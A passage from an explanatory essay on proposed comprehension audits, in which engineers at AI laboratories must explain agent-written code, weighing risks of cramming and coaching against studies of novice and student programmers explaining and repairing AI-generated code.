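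The estimate for the pilot leaves out the largest item, the time people would need to understand their work well enough to pass. If agents produce in a day what takes a week to understand, the laboratory has to slow down or accept failed audits. This is part of the purpose for Bodkin and colleagues, who want the audits to counteract the pressure to automate more.

### Coaching and cramming

A team that expects an audit can rehearse for it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the auditors would prepare in secret, give little notice and follow up on any answer that sounded memorized. The protection from discipline should also weaken the motive to cheat.

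These measures should catch an engineer who has only prepared a speech, but they are less effective against one who spends two evenings having an agent explain the code. The auditors would look for decision records from the time of the work, but agents can write those too. An engineer who has crammed does now understand the audited contribution and can help repair it. But passing the audit this way makes the unaudited contributions look better understood than they are.

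In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested a requirement to explain code before adding it. Seventy-eight novices, divided into three groups of 26, built a web application for choosing courses. One group worked without AI and another used it freely. The third had to explain AI-written code to a second AI model, which blocked the code until it accepted the explanation.

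Of the rejected explanations, 62% merely repeated the prompt or the names in the code. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average, and after each rejection the model asked questions that hinted at what was missing. A human auditor trying to help could coach people toward a pass in the same way.

### Whether explaining a design reveals a defect

After participants had finished building, Sankaranarayanan took away the AI, put the same fault into every participant's program and gave them 30 minutes to repair it. Sixteen of the 26 who had explained their code succeeded (62%), compared with six of 26 who had used AI freely (23%) and 18 of 26 who had worked without it (69%). Explaining the code had made building take about a third longer (65 minutes instead of 48).

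The difference is large, but the design favored the group that had to explain the code. The standard question asked how the code handled state updates (changes to the data the program keeps while it runs), and the planted fault was in that part. Participants also knew that the symptom was courses vanishing when the page reloaded. The experiment is therefore better evidence that explaining code helps people repair a known fault than that it helps them notice an unknown one.

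*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) addresses the second question more directly. Its 35 participants each wrote one short Java program themselves and another with an AI chat tool, then looked for faults that the researchers had inserted. They found 11% more faults in the code they had written themselves and finished the search 20% faster. This is a modest advantage, and the programs were short enough for a reader to work out from scratch. Participants who relied heavily on the chat tool and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well.

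Good results from an agent don't show that its user would pass an audit. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a small game website. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that offered only short, general examples. The agent's users produced more accurate websites but scored much lower on questions about their own code. This test was harder than an audit because students could see only a few snippets of their code while answering, whereas contributors in an audit can open the code.

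An audit can expose a defect when the contributors' account conflicts with the code. This happened with the unfinished runs because the auditor asked about a run that stopped early. In the booking example, the developer could explain the new shared date file, and the refund error would come up only if the auditor asked about a guest who cancels on the deadline day. A team can also understand what its code does but be wrong about what the code should do.

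### A pilot nobody has run

Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. In the pilot they propose, two auditors would grade each contribution separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. Agreement would show that they apply the rules consistently, but both could still mistake a speaker's fluency for understanding.

The researchers admit that if the pilot found few gaps, they could not tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy to pass. They could find out by including some people who ought to fail, such as engineers who have had one day to study a colleague's contribution, without telling the auditors who they are. The pilot would also impose no binding pause, so it could not test whether a laboratory would hold back a release because its engineers could not explain it.
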